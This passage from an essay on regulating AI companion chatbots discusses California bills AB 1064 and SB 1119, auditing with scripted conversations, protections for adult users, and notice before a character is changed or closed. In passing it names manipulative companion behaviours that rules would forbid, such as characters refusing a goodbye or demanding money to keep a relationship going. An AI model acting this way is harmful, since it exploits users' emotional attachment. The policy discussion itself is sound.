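California's legislature considered a broad version of such a rule in AB 1064. According to the Senate committee, an early draft would have prohibited companions likely to cause a child "to develop an ongoing emotional attachment". Newsom vetoed a later version in October 2025 because he thought it could amount to a total ban on minors using chatbots. SB 1119 mostly avoids this problem by listing things a character should not do. An auditor can test for these behaviors with scripted conversations, much as De Freitas and his colleagues tested how companion apps respond to a goodbye.

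Some of the same rules could protect adults without limiting their choice of companion. Firms could make characters as affectionate as users like, but the characters could not refuse a goodbye or demand money to keep the relationship going. Users could still ask for a possessive vampire. These rules would not help the 20-minute subscriber if ordinary warmth makes the character hard to give up, but accepting that limit may be better than having a regulator decide how warm a character can be.

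The law could also do more for users when a firm changes or closes a character. The Chinese draft required firms to handle shutdowns responsibly, but neither SB 243 nor New York's companion law requires firms to warn users beforehand. A notice period would have given Replika's users time to prepare for the change in February 2023, without anyone having to decide whether their attachment was healthy.
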